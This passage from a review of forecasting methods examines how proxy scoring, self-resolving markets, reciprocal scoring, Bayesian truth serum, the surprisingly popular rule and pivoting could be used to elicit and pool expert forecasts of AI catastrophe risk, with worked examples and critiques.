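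Wang and colleagues found little benefit when each person had answered relatively few questions. They also advise caution when forecasters discuss the questions first, as the skeptics and the concerned group did, or when they are AI systems trained on similar data. Hege and Kutyniok's results suggest that proxy scoring may still work on ordinary questions despite similar training data. The similarity could be a more serious problem for AIRO's four models, whose errors about catastrophe may be closely correlated.

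Lehmann's more basic objection is that tests like these reuse forecasts from people who expected to be judged against real outcomes, so the tests can't show how people behave when their pay depends on a proxy. They mainly show that proxy scores can measure accuracy when forecasts are already honest.

*Improving Low-Probability Judgments* (Atanasov et al., 2025) compares how different scoring rules affect people's forecasts of unlikely events. According to Lehmann, proxy scoring made the forecasts significantly more accurate than simply asking for them, and it worked about as well as the Brier score. This is encouraging for forecasting AI risk, since both groups' forecasts are well below 50% and the skeptics' is very small. The result suggests that people may think harder about a small probability when they expect it to be compared with a proxy. But it can't show whether a proxy made from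 the skeptics' and the concerned group's forecasts would be unbiased.

Other results in Lehmann's review are mixed. In a 2018 study of Australian film revenues, people earned more for forecasts close to the group's median, and they did better than chance. The same people were much more accurate on other questions where researchers scored them against outcomes, though those questions may have been easier. A 2023 proposal by Atanasov, Karger and Tetlock combines proxy scores on open questions with ordinary scores on resolved ones. Researchers could identify skilled forecasters faster with the combined scores than with track records alone, but the proxy scores were very informative in one tournament and barely informative in another. Lehmann could not find an explanation for the difference.

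### A market that pays out on its own last forecast

Ada would have reported honestly if Ben had been able to draw a hundred balls. The self-resolving market designed by Srinivasan and colleagues uses this idea by scoring people against someone who has seen much more evidence than they have. It works as follows:

1. Participants arrive one at a time, and each takes part only once. She sees all earlier forecasts, adds her own evidence and posts a new probability.
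2. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability, such as 1%.
3. The last forecast before it closes, R, becomes the proxy for the outcome.
4. Everyone except the last k participants receives a payment that depends on whether she moved the market toward R or away from it.
5. The last k participants receive a flat fee.

If a participant moves the forecast from q₀ to q, her payment is

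R ln(q/q₀) + (1 − R) ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀)).

This is how much she would improve the market's expected log score if R were the true probability. It equals the reduction in cross-entropy, a measure of how badly one probability predicts another.

Suppose the question is which urn the coin flip selected, the market opens at 50%, and each participant draws one ball in private. The first draws red and posts 67%. The second also draws red and posts 80%. The third draws white and moves the forecast back to 67%. If the market eventually closes at 80%, the first earns 0.149, the second earns 0.044 and the third loses 0.044. The third was unlucky, but reporting honestly was still the best choice before anyone knew the final forecast. Participants who repeat the previous forecast earn nothing.

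### Why honesty can be an equilibrium

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can expect to gain by lying if everyone else is honest. Suppose a participant reports what she believes and everyone after her adds their own evidence honestly. She then expects the final forecast to equal her current belief on average, because she can't expect new evidence to raise or lower that belief on average. Her expected payment is highest when she reports the average final forecast she expects, so she should report her belief.

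She might still be tempted to mislead the people who come after her, because they will believe her report and move the final forecast toward it. The formula also gives a higher score for agreeing on a forecast near 0% or 100% than on one near 50%, so she has a reason to exaggerate. The remedy is to ensure that enough independent evidence arrives after her report to make her influence negligible.

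How many later draws are enough depends on the evidence. For the urn, a sufficient condition in the paper requires six. If different draws led to forecasts ten times closer together in log-odds, with everything else the same, the condition would require 84, because a small exaggeration costs a participant very little. The last few participants receive a flat fee because too few people come after them, but nobody knows when the market will close. With k = 6 and a 1% chance of closing after each forecast, every participant has a 94% chance that her payment will depend on her forecast.

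The proof requires that participants maximize their expected payment, share a prior, and know that all the others do the same. Their evidence must be independent conditional on the truth, which is also a standard condition for honest trading in ordinary prediction markets. There must be many participants, each with some evidence, and no single piece of evidence can be decisive.

### Does the market have an anchor?

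In an ordinary market whose contracts pay the market's own closing price, nothing ties that price to the event. If everyone expects it to close at 2%, 2% is the right price, and the same goes for 10%. A trader with good evidence that the event's probability is 20% would expect to lose money by buying above the expected close, unless she thought others would follow her.

Srinivasan and colleagues partly answer this objection. Their participants trade only once and can't predict when the market will close, so they have less opportunity to manipulate it. If everyone repeats the same number, everyone earns zero, which is less than they would expect to earn by sharing their evidence honestly. The organizer can also have trusted people make the last k forecasts, which would give everyone before them a reason to be honest.

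But forecasters may prefer earning nothing for no work to earning a little for weeks of reading. Srinivasan and colleagues leave accounting for this effort to later research. A flat fee also gives trusted participants no financial reason to study the question, so the anchor would depend on their professional pride.

### The two groups in one market

The common prior assumption fails most seriously between the skeptics and the concerned group. Suppose an organizer picks trusted final participants at random from both groups, and they answer honestly but hardly react to the other side's forecasts, as in the 2023 debate. If the last participant is equally likely to come from either group, the final forecast will be 0.12% or 20%, with an average of 10.06%. Every earlier participant who wants to maximize her payment should then post 10.06%, whatever she believes about the risk of catastrophe.

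If three quarters of the possible final participants are skeptics, everyone should post 5.09% instead. A concerned participant who moved the market from there to their honest estimate of 20% would expect to lose 0.09. The price would therefore depend on whom the organizer trusts, much as the mean in proxy scoring depends on who is invited. Without trusted final participants, the problem is worse, because everyone has to guess what later participants will guess, and no particular price is correct.

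More participants would not solve this. In the urn example, later draws outweigh a false report because everyone agrees on what a red ball means. If the skeptics and the concerned group interpret the same finding differently, each new participant adds another opinion about what it means.

Independence is also doubtful, since most of the evidence about AI risk is public. Suppose the market stands at 1%, and five participants in a row have read about the same alarming experiment, which should triple the odds once. If each thinks she is the only one who knows about it, they will triple the odds five times and raise the forecast to 71%. In an ordinary market, they would eventually be penalized for that mistake when the outcome was known, but in a self-resolving market they could all profit if nobody corrected it before the close.

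The need for many participants is easier to meet, since LEAP alone has 339 experts, but it is less clear how many of them have evidence the others lack.

Srinivasan and colleagues consider experiments the most important next step. Lehmann reports that self-resolving markets have done well in existing studies, and suggests trying them on play-money sites to see whether experienced traders can manipulate them. For AI risk, separate markets for skeptics and for the concerned may be more promising than one market for both. Skeptics who start from similar assumptions could use theirs to combine what they separately know about a new model, and the concerned group could do the same. The two prices might still be far apart, but each would more plausibly reflect its own group's evidence.

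## Reciprocal scoring: predicting what other forecasters will say

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed a method for questions that nobody can score against an outcome, such as the effect of a policy that no government adopted. Reciprocal scoring needs only two groups and a deadline, whereas a self-resolving market needs many people who arrive one at a time, each with some evidence of their own.

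The organizers recruit people with strong forecasting records, split them into two groups that can't communicate, and ask everyone to predict the other group's median forecast. If a forecaster reports r and the other group's median is M, her penalty is (r − M)², and a smaller penalty earns a larger prize. Like any proxy made from forecasts, this penalty can be calculated without waiting for the outcome, so the organizers can pay people within days for forecasts about 2100.

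Reciprocal scoring is proxy scoring with the other group's median as the proxy, except that the two groups are predicting each other. In 1936 the economist John Maynard Keynes compared the stock market to a newspaper contest in which readers picked the prettiest faces from a page of photographs, and the winner was the reader whose picks came closest to the average choice. A reader who wants to win picks the faces she expects the others to pick, and they do the same.

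### Anna, Bob and Charlie

Karger and colleagues illustrate the danger with three forecasters asked to predict how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. Each can answer zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after building a serious model. They answer separately and win a prize only if all three give the same number.

If all three answer zero, nobody can gain by switching alone, so this is an equilibrium. The same is true if all three answer 100 million or all three answer 500 million. The organizers can't reward the right answer, because they asked the question to find out what it was.

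To remove the lazy equilibria, Karger and colleagues assume that Anna works hard whatever the others do, and that Bob and Charlie know somebody is working hard. They also assume a common prior, meaning that everyone expects people who work hard to arrive at the same number. Bob and Charlie can then win only by matching Anna, so they have to do the work and answer 500 million.

The paper's conclusion that this is the only equilibrium left is slightly too strong. If Charlie answers zero anyway, Bob can't win whatever he says, so both could go on answering zero. But the hardworking equilibrium is the only one in which anybody gets paid.

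The argument is even weaker under the payment rule that Karger and colleagues recommend in practice, which rewards closeness to the other group's median. One hardworking person can't move a median. If Anna is in a group of 50 and the other 49 answer zero, the group's median is zero, and the other group's members win the full prize by also answering zero. For the argument to hold, forecasters would have to believe that about half of the other group is working hard.

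For AI catastrophe, the common prior is the hardest assumption to satisfy. The skeptics and the concerned group both worked hard in the 2023 debate and ended with forecasts of 0.12% and 20%, respectively. Bob could be sure that Anna has done the work and still not know whether she will say 0.12% or 20%.

### A model of honest reporting

A second model in the paper allows for forecasters who care about the truth as well as the prize. Each of them is trying to estimate an unknown number θ, such as next year's deaths from a disease. By putting in effort e, a forecaster obtains a piece of evidence θᵢ that is right on average and has a variance of 1/e, so more effort makes it more precise. The effort costs her C(e). If she reports f, her utility is

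U = −α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e),

where f̄ is the average of the other forecasters' reports, α is how much she cares about being right, and π is the size of the prize for being close to the others.

She doesn't know θ or f̄, so she works with the values E[θ] and E[f̄] that she expects given her evidence. Setting the derivative with respect to f to zero gives

α(f − E[θ]) + π(f − E[f̄]) = 0,

and therefore

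f = (αE[θ] + πE[f̄]) / (α + π).

Her best report is a weighted average of what she believes and what she expects the others to say. (The 2021 paper omits the division by α + π. With α = 1 and π = 3, a forecaster who expects both numbers to be 10 would then have to report 40. The 2022 report by Karger and colleagues has the correct weights.)

In this model, each forecaster knows nothing about θ except her own evidence, so her best guess of θ is θᵢ. If the others report honestly, θᵢ is also her best guess of their average, so she reports what she believes. The organizers can then raise the prize to get more effort without distorting the answers.

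Caring about the truth keeps the group honest. Suppose α = 1 and π = 3, and everyone expects the others to add 4 to what they believe. Each forecaster's best response is to add 3. If they all expect that, each should add 2.25, and so on, until the exaggeration shrinks toward zero. But if α is zero, no one has a reason to stop adding 4, or any other number the group expects.

The honest result also depends on the forecasters having no shared starting point, which is rare. Suppose everyone has read a published estimate of 200,000 deaths, and one forecaster's own research points to 300,000. She trusts the two equally, so her best estimate is 250,000. But she expects the others to stay close to the published estimate, partly because they expect her to do the same. With α = 1 and π = 3, the formula implies that each forecaster moves only a fifth of the way from the published figure toward her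 own evidence, so this one reports 220,000. If the prize were three times as large and her evidence equally precise, she would report about 209,000. A larger prize can therefore lead forecasters to reveal less of their research, even if it also leads them to do more.

Forecasters of AI catastrophe have several published estimates to stay close to, including the medians from the XPT and LEAP.

### A test on ten short-run questions

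To test the method on real people, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 participants from the survey site Prolific in June 2021 to forecast ten quantities for June 30, including New York's COVID-19 cases, the oil price, the temperature in Sydney and the number of earthquakes worldwide. For each one, participants gave a middle estimate and four other values, ranging from a 5th to a 95th percentile.

The researchers assigned the participants at random to three groups. In the Brier group, the five people whose forecasts came closest to the outcomes would win $100 each. In the reciprocal group, the same prizes would go to the five who came closest to the forecasts of a separate panel of 17 superforecasters. The control group's prizes depended on a lottery. In the table, zero is the control group's mean error, and a more negative number means greater accuracy:

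| Group | People | Median error, middle estimate | Median error, all five values | Median time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |
| Brier | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
| Reciprocal | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 minutes |

On the main measure, which uses the middle estimate, the reciprocal group was about as accurate as the Brier group (p = 0.40), and both clearly beat the control group. On the secondary measure, which uses all five values, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the Brier group (p = 0.03).

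The secondary result may not matter much, because that measure is not a proper score. It adds up the squared distances between the outcome and each of the five values, so a forecaster would expect to do best by giving her mean estimate five times, which hides her uncertainty. The Brier group's typical range from lowest to highest value was narrower than the reciprocal group's on eight of the ten questions and equally wide on the other two.

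A more serious limitation is that the two groups were not predicting each other. The superforecasters competed to predict the actual oil price and weather, and only the Prolific participants had to predict someone else's forecasts. Lehmann therefore considers the experiment much closer to proxy scoring than to reciprocal scoring. The superforecasters could not settle into a low-effort equilibrium, because their prizes depended on what happened on June 30. Prizes for a panel forecasting a catastrophe in 2100 could not depend on the outcome in this way.

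Some of the gap between the groups could also come from telling people that accuracy matters, regardless of what their forecasts are scored against. The reciprocal group read that superforecasters are known to be very accurate, and that the best way to win was to be as accurate as possible themselves. The control group read that they should answer as they would if a friend had asked for their opinion. The reciprocal group also read that the superforecasters' scores would depend on matching other superforecasters, although the paper describes a panel scored on outcomes. Lehmann writes that participants learned nothing about how the panel was scored, but the training screens in the paper's appendix include this explanation.

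The median forecasts in the appendix suggest that the reciprocal group did mostly aim for accuracy. Its members could win money for matching the superforecasters, while the Brier group's could win money for matching reality, yet the reciprocal group's medians were closer to the superforecasters' on only three of the ten questions. For daily COVID-19 cases in New York, the superforecasters' median was 165, the Brier group's was 217, and the reciprocal group's was 243, the same as the control group's. This is encouraging for getting honest effort on short-run questions, but it is little evidence of what happens when predicting other people and predicting the world require different answers.

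### Two teams forecast the effects of COVID-19 policies

The second study came closer to the real method. In the summer of 2020, Karger and colleagues recruited two teams of about a dozen people each, all with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. The teams had two weeks to forecast how many Americans would die of COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021, and how those numbers would change if the government immediately adopted any of 11 policies or either of two combinations of policies. Each forecaster's bonus depended on how close her forecasts were to the other team's median.

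The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020 and 0.85 for 2021. Their combined forecasts favored a package of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order, which they expected to save over 40,000 lives in 2020. They expected a $20 billion vaccine prize to save almost nobody that year.

Nobody can check these effects directly, because the government didn't adopt the policies as described, so Karger and colleagues compare them with later research. Some of that research agrees with the teams, for example in finding that bans on large gatherings did relatively little and that strict mask rules probably did more than closing schools. But the teams ranked the stay-at-home order as the most effective single policy, and several later studies found only weak evidence that such orders worked. Karger and colleagues suggest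 that the order in their question was stricter than most real ones.

The baseline forecasts did resolve, and they were much too low. The combined median for 2020 was about 280,000 deaths, but almost 379,000 people died. For 2021 the median was about 110,000 and the 95th percentile 300,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September. So people with excellent records, working hard under reciprocal scoring, can still give ranges that miss the outcome. Their ranking of policies could still be right, since a forecaster can misjudge the size of an epidemic and know which measures work best.

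After the tournament, 19 of the forecasters completed an anonymous survey. Twelve said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they sometimes hadn't, and estimated the average difference from their true beliefs at about 15%. The most common reason, which seven people gave, was that their own team's median seemed a good guide to the other team's, even if their own was inaccurate. Five thought they could spot patterns in how forecasters would answer, four expected the other team to be biased, and three thought they knew something the other team didn't.

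### Objections and the authors' replies

Those reasons match the objections Karger and colleagues had anticipated. A forecaster who knows something the other group doesn't has an incentive to ignore it. Lehmann explains the problem with a game in which two players see the same picture and win if they label it identically. A player who recognizes an Iberian lynx is more likely to win by writing "lynx", because her partner probably can't tell the difference.

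The proposed remedy is to use large teams that share everything they find. A forecaster who has read an important article in an obscure language might think that each member of the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding it. If that team has 50 members, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so she should take the article into account.

The calculation is sensitive to the 10% figure. If each person's chance is 1%, there is about a 60% chance that the whole team misses the article. Whoever finds it must also persuade enough teammates to move the median. Some information about AI can't be shared at all. An employee of an AI company who has seen an unreleased model, and has promised not to discuss it, should expect the other team's median not to reflect what she knows, so she does best to leave it out of her own report.

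Shared bias is harder to fix. Karger and colleagues recommend recruiting superforecasters, whose calibration on many subjects gives everyone a reason to expect unbiased answers. But the XPT's superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3% chance of winning mathematical Olympiad gold as early as it did. If a colleague had thought the chance was 30%, scoring her against their forecast would have given her a penalty of 0.077 for saying so and none for saying 2.3%. Reciprocal scoring would therefore have given her an incentive to withhold a useful disagreement. Scored against the outcome, her 30% would have earned a Brier score of 0.49, better than their 0.95. Karger and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that agreement between teams "may reflect shared misconceptions".

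Forecasters who see a crowd's median before answering can appear skilled just by copying it. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) reports one top forecaster's opinion that a newcomer who copied Metaculus's community median on every question could reach the site's top 100 within months. In the COVID-19 study, participants could see their own team's median after the first four days. The study's remedies are to choose forecasters who value their reputations, require visible contributions to the team's discussion, and have outside judges grade the reasoning.

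A forecaster could also agree on an answer with a friend on the other team. Organizers can make this harder by keeping the teams anonymous, adding more teams, or comparing each person with randomly chosen members of other teams.

### When each camp knows what the other thinks

All these remedies assume that forecasters can't guess the other group's answer without studying the question. Karger and colleagues made this a condition of the method in 2022. If a group believes that the other group is made up of "crazy China hawks" obsessed with biological war, it can skip the analysis and report whatever it expects hawks to say.

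After their debate, the skeptics and the concerned group fail this condition completely. If each camp formed its own team and expected the other to report honestly, every skeptic would score best by reporting 20% and every concerned forecaster by reporting 0.12%. An outsider who took these reports as the forecasters' own beliefs would mistake each camp for the other.

Mixing the camps at random avoids this, but the result is almost as strange. Suppose an organizer randomly divides 11 skeptics and 11 concerned forecasters into two teams of 11. One team must have a skeptical majority and the other a concerned majority, so if everyone answers honestly, their medians will be 0.12% and 20% respectively.

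A skeptic doesn't know which team has which majority, but her own presence raises the chance of a skeptical majority on her team to 59%. She therefore expects the other team's median to average 11.8%, while a concerned forecaster likewise expects 8.3%. If they follow their incentives, the skeptics will report a higher risk than the concerned group. If everyone anticipates this, and anticipates that the others will too, the reports converge on 10.06%, the arithmetic mean of the two camps' forecasts. The organizer would then see all 22 forecasters agree on a risk of about one in ten, although none of them believes that figure.

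Organizers could instead ask people openly for each camp's view. Karger and colleagues describe a 2021 proposal by Scoblic and others, who identified four schools of thought about China and argued that the best forecasters would be those who could predict what each school would say. For AI risk, organizers could ask everyone to predict both the skeptics' median forecast and the concerned group's. The answers would show who understands the other side. But after two months of debate, most participants could probably get both medians roughly right, and knowing the medians wouldn't help anyone decide between them.

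### Better predictors gave lower risks in the XPT

The XPT's organizers used reciprocal scoring on a larger scale. According to *The Extinction Tournament*, most of the prize money was for things other than forecasting extinction, such as persuading other participants, forecasting intermediate steps like a small pandemic, and guessing what others would guess. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* calls skill at this last task intersubjective accuracy. The institute is testing whether intersubjective accuracy and persuasiveness are early signs of reliable long-range forecasting.

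Participants with higher intersubjective accuracy gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. *The Wisdom of Many in Few* provides some support for treating intersubjective accuracy as a sign of good judgment, because it reports that similarity to one's peers can identify talented forecasters before any question resolves. That finding alone does not establish that the people with the best judgment are less worried.

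The same pattern could appear without anyone having insight into the risk. People tend to assume that others think as they do, a bias called the false-consensus effect. Suppose a panel has 12 skeptics at 0.12% and 10 concerned forecasters at 20%, and everyone guesses that the panel's median equals her own forecast. The median is 0.12%, so the skeptics get perfect scores. With 10 skeptics and 12 concerned forecasters, the concerned group would get them instead. Superforecasters outnumbered experts in the XPT, and a commenter on the announcement noted that 51% of experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. Both would tend to pull the panel's median toward the superforecasters' lower numbers.

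The error measure can also favor low forecasts. If the true median is 1%, a guess of 0.01% misses by 0.99 percentage points and a guess of 10% misses by 9. Squared error makes the second miss more than 80 times as bad, but in log-odds it is only about half the size of the first. A ranking based on percentage points will therefore make low guessers look skilled, even when their guesses are off by a larger factor.

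The pattern held for every source of risk, but this also doesn't add much evidence, because the results partly repeat each other. The institute found that people who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and pathogens too.

To separate insight from closeness to the median, researchers could compare only people whose own forecasts were similar. If the people in each group who predicted the median better also did better on resolved questions, closeness to the median could not explain it. Researchers could also score predictions of each camp's median separately. A skeptic who predicts the concerned experts' median well can't be projecting her own opinion, although she might be remembering what they wrote. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports that participants had exchanged millions of words by the end of the tournament.

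The resolved XPT questions provide a partial check. If skill at predicting others came from a general skill that also led people to give lower risk estimates, we might expect people who scored better on those questions to give lower estimates too. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation. This doesn't rule out the insight explanation, since the scores are noisy and two traits can each be correlated with a third without being correlated with each other. But on present evidence, closeness to a low median is at least as good an explanation, and intersubjective accuracy gives a government little reason to move its estimate from 20% toward 0.12%.

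### What will the panel say in 2030?

Predictions of other people's judgments are also easy to misreport as the forecasters' own beliefs. This happened in 2025 with a question in the LEAP panel's first survey. The survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of panelists would say in 2030 that each scenario best matched what had happened. The average expert predicted that 23% would choose the rapid scenario.

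The institute's report originally presented this as a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario, but a footnote described it as the probability that the panelists would choose that scenario. titotal, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that these are different questions and that the experts had not been asked either one.

In titotal's example, an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She also thinks the panel is fallible. If progress is rapid, there is a 90% chance that "rapid" will be its most common answer, and if progress isn't rapid, there is still a 20% chance. The probability that the panel will choose "rapid" is then

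0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 0.361,

or about 36%. Even if the panel has only a 10% chance of being wrong either way, the answer is 28%.

The best answer to the question about percentages of panelists also depends on the scoring rule. Say the expert expects 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% if it isn't. Weighted by her probabilities, the average is again 36%, which is her best answer under squared error, the rule titotal reports was used for this question. Under absolute error, her best answer would be the median, 20%.

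| Question | Best answer from someone who gives rapid progress a 23% chance |
|---|---|
| Will progress be rapid? | 23% |
| Will "rapid" be the panel's most common answer? | 36% |
| What percentage of panelists will say "rapid"? | 36% (squared error) or 20% (absolute error) |

An expert with these views of the panel who answered 23% under squared error would believe that rapid progress has only about a 4% chance, while one who misread the question and gave her own probability would believe the chance is 23%. At least one superforecaster did misread it and said so on the forum, and titotal suspects that many others did too. The published average doesn't show how many experts answered each question.

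The institute corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It also defended the question. People may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed, so the institute couldn't score a direct forecast objectively, but it can count the panelists' answers. Ezra Karger gave the example of a stubborn panelist, Bob, who will say "rapid" whatever happens. Asking Bob to predict his peers' answers gets useful information that his own verdict would not provide, and researchers can reward him for accuracy. Karger also argued that several pieces of evidence supported each of the report's five main findings. titotal accepted that the error didn't overturn the rest of the 18-question report.

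The defense is reasonable for scoring. The 2030 panel will have watched five more years of AI progress, so its verdict will be connected to events in a way that today's median forecast for 2100 is not. But as titotal replied, one question can't separate a person's view of AI from her view of the panel. An answer of 50% could come from someone who thinks rapid progress is as likely as not and expects a unanimous panel, or from someone who expects half the panelists to say "rapid" no matter what happens.

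titotal suggests asking experts directly for the probability of each scenario, then asking which answer will be most common on the panel and how many panelists will agree with them if their preferred scenario comes true. The institute could score the predictions about the panel in 2030. The direct probabilities would go unscored, but they would show what the experts believe.

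## Bayesian truth serum and the surprisingly popular answer

titotal's suggestion gives each expert two tasks, to state her own view and to predict what the rest of the panel will say. In 2004 Drazen Prelec, a professor at MIT, proposed a way to pay people for both at once, which he called the Bayesian truth serum. It rewards an answer for being more common than people predicted and, like proxy scoring, requires no outcome.

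### How the score works

Let x₁, …, xₘ be the shares of people who give each of m possible answers, and y₁, …, yₘ the geometric means of everyone's predictions of those shares. A person who gives answer k and predicts the shares z₁, …, zₘ scores

ln(xₖ/yₖ) + x₁ ln(z₁/x₁) + … + xₘ ln(zₘ/xₘ).

The first logarithm is the answer term, which is positive if her answer is more common than predicted. The rest is the prediction term, which is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise.

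Ada and Ben's urns can show how this works. This time each member of a large group draws one ball in private from the chosen urn, and the organizer asks everyone which color they drew, but can't check. Someone who drew red believes there is a two-thirds chance that the urn is red, so she expects 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9 of the group to have drawn red. Someone who drew white expects 4/9. If the urn is in fact red and everyone is honest, they score:

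| | Drew red | Drew white |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Predicted share of red | 55.6% | 44.4% |
| Answer term | 0.257 | −0.362 |
| Prediction term | −0.026 | −0.100 |
| Total | 0.231 | −0.462 |

The people who drew white lose, but honesty was still their best choice before they knew the result. Each of them thought the white urn was twice as likely, and with that urn "white" would have been the surprisingly common answer. Their expected score on the answer term was 0.05 for telling the truth and -0.16 for lying.

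### What honesty depends on

The argument requires people to share a common prior and to treat their own view as evidence about other people's views, as when those who drew red predict more red than those who drew white. Each person must also expect the others to be honest. If everyone reported the opposite color and adjusted their predictions to match, they would earn the same scores as they would for honest reports.

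The group also has to be large, so that no one's own answer changes the shares much. Lehmann notes that later versions need only two or three people but are usually more complicated. The original also works only when people choose their answers from a list, so a panel forecasting AI catastrophe would have to choose between probability ranges or say whether the risk is above some threshold.

The common prior assumption can at least be tested here. Lehmann points out that it implies two people who make the same prediction about others must hold the same view. The assumption fails for the skeptics and the concerned group, because members of both camps could correctly predict how the panel would split.

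Suppose a large panel, divided equally between the camps, must say whether the risk is above 1%. If half say yes and everyone predicted that half would, the answer term is ln(0.5/0.5) = 0 for both answers, so a skeptic earns the same whichever she gives. This is better than reciprocal scoring, which would pay her to report the other camp's number, but it gives her no more reason to be honest than a flat fee would. With only 11 people in each camp, she would earn slightly more by lying, because switching sides would make her new answer more common than predicted.

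### Choosing the answer that beats expectations

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, use the same two questions to choose an answer rather than to pay people. They choose the answer that gets more support than people predicted, which they call the surprisingly popular answer.

Their best-known example asks whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large and historic city. Those who say no probably know that the capital is Harrisburg, and they expect to be outvoted. RetailWire reports that about a third of a group of MIT students correctly said no, compared with a predicted share of 23%. "No" was therefore surprisingly popular, although it lost the vote.

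To see why this should work, suppose 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital and 60% would if it weren't. Anyone unsure which is true will predict a share between 60% and 90%. If the real share is 60%, fewer people say yes than the average prediction, and more say no than predicted.

Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge, where people mostly predicted that others' answers would split roughly evenly. The economist Aurelien Baillon told MIT News that the rule picks the majority's answer if people know nothing about others' views and predict a 50–50 split.

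Of these examples, the art prices are the most like a rare catastrophe. A typical art professional shown a work worth $100,000 had a 30% chance of judging it to be worth more than $30,000, but the majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The professionals all knew that expensive works are rare, and a vote counts that shared knowledge once for every voter. The surprisingly popular rule lowered the share of votes needed for an "expensive" verdict from half to about a quarter.

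Lehmann objects that Prelec and colleagues compared their rule with weak alternatives, and reports that in several later studies the rule did little or no better than simpler methods.

### Why the forecasts alone are not enough

Prelec and colleagues also prove a result that affects every pooling formula. Even with unlimited numbers of perfect reasoners, their probabilities alone cannot reveal which answer is correct. The proof uses two imaginary questions, modeled on Philadelphia and on Columbia, which really is the capital of South Carolina:

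| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Shared starting probability of "yes" | 58% | 33% |
| Share voting yes if the answer is yes | 95% | 67% |
| Share voting yes if the answer is no | 67% | 17% |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |
| Actual share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Probability of "yes", according to yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Probability of "yes", according to no voters | 17% | 17% |
| Share of yes votes predicted by yes voters | 86% | 50% |
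| Share of yes votes predicted by no voters | 71% | 25% |

The votes and probabilities are identical for the two questions, so the mean, the log-odds pool and any extremized version each give the same result for both. Only the predictions of the vote differ. Both groups overestimate the yes vote for Philadelphia and underestimate it for Columbia.

This problem is closely related to the one with extremizing, whose result depended on a starting point that nobody could establish. Predictions about other people's answers can supply the missing information, but only if everyone shares a starting point.

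### An informed minority and a shared mistake

The surprisingly popular rule isn't useful for the yes-or-no question of whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, because forecasters who put the probability at 20% and at 0.12% would both vote no. Prelec and colleagues advise asking what current evidence supports, since votes can't reveal more than that.

Here is an invented case in which the rule finds a minority that knows more. Several hundred specialists each test a different advanced AI system for signs of hidden dangerous goals. If such goals are common, 30% of the specialists will find a sign. If they aren't, 5% will, because of false alarms. Everyone knows these figures and starts with a 10% probability that hidden goals are common. Each then votes yes if her probability has risen above 10%:

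| | Found a sign | Found nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that hidden goals are common | 40% | 7.6% |
| Vote | Yes | No |
| Predicted share of yes votes | 15% | 6.9% |

If hidden goals are common, 30% vote yes. The average prediction of the yes vote is 9.3%, so "yes" is surprisingly popular, and the rule correctly picks it even though 70% vote no. The mean of the specialists' probabilities would be only 17%, although their combined evidence is overwhelming. If hidden goals are not common, 5% vote yes against a prediction of 7.3%, and the rule correctly picks "no". The rule doesn't estimate how likely hidden goals are to kill a tenth of humanity, which would need a separate forecast.

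Now suppose that all the specialists use the same testing software, and that it gives false alarms for 30% of harmless systems instead of the 5% everyone believes. Hidden goals are not common, but 30% of the specialists vote yes. Their predictions are the same as before, and the rule picks "yes" again. The votes and predictions are identical in the two cases, so no calculation on them can tell the cases apart.

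The rule fails differently when the camps already know each other's published figures. Suppose 12 concerned forecasters say the risk is above 1%, 10 skeptics say it isn't, and everyone predicts an even split. "Yes" gets 55% of the votes instead of the predicted 50%, so it is surprisingly popular, but only because the organizers invited two more concerned forecasters than skeptics.

### Correcting a probability for shared evidence

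Other methods use people's predictions about the group to adjust an average rather than to choose an answer. *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information is Shared* (Palley and Soll, 2019) proposes asking each person for her own estimate and for her prediction of everyone else's average. Let f be the mean estimate and g the mean prediction. Someone who knows only the public evidence expects others to agree with her, while someone who also has private evidence expects others to be closer to the public view than she is. Therefore g is closer to the public view than f is, and the sign of f − g shows whether the private evidence supports a higher or lower estimate.

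The correction, called pivoting, moves the mean further in that direction. Palley and Soll's minimal pivot is f + (f − g), or 2f − g. *Neutral Pivoting* (Rilling, 2024) doubles the correction to get 3f − 2g. For a large group, the ideal correction is (f − g)/(pw), where p is the share of people with private evidence and w is the weight they give it, but an organizer rarely knows either number.

Suppose the public evidence about some risk points to 2%. Half the panel are insiders, whose private evidence averages 10%, and they give it the same weight as the public evidence. The insiders say 6% on average, the others say 2%, and f is 4%. An insider who believes 6% expects other insiders' private evidence to average 6% as well, which would put their estimates at 4%. She therefore predicts a panel average of 3%, while the others predict 2%, so g is 2.5%. The results are:

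| Method | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Mean | 4% |
| Minimal pivot | 5.5% |
| Neutral pivot | 7% |
| Ideal correction, with p = w = 0.5 | 10% |

In a large panel, the insiders' separate pieces of evidence together far outweigh the public evidence, so 10% is right. The mean is too low because it counts the public evidence once for every person.

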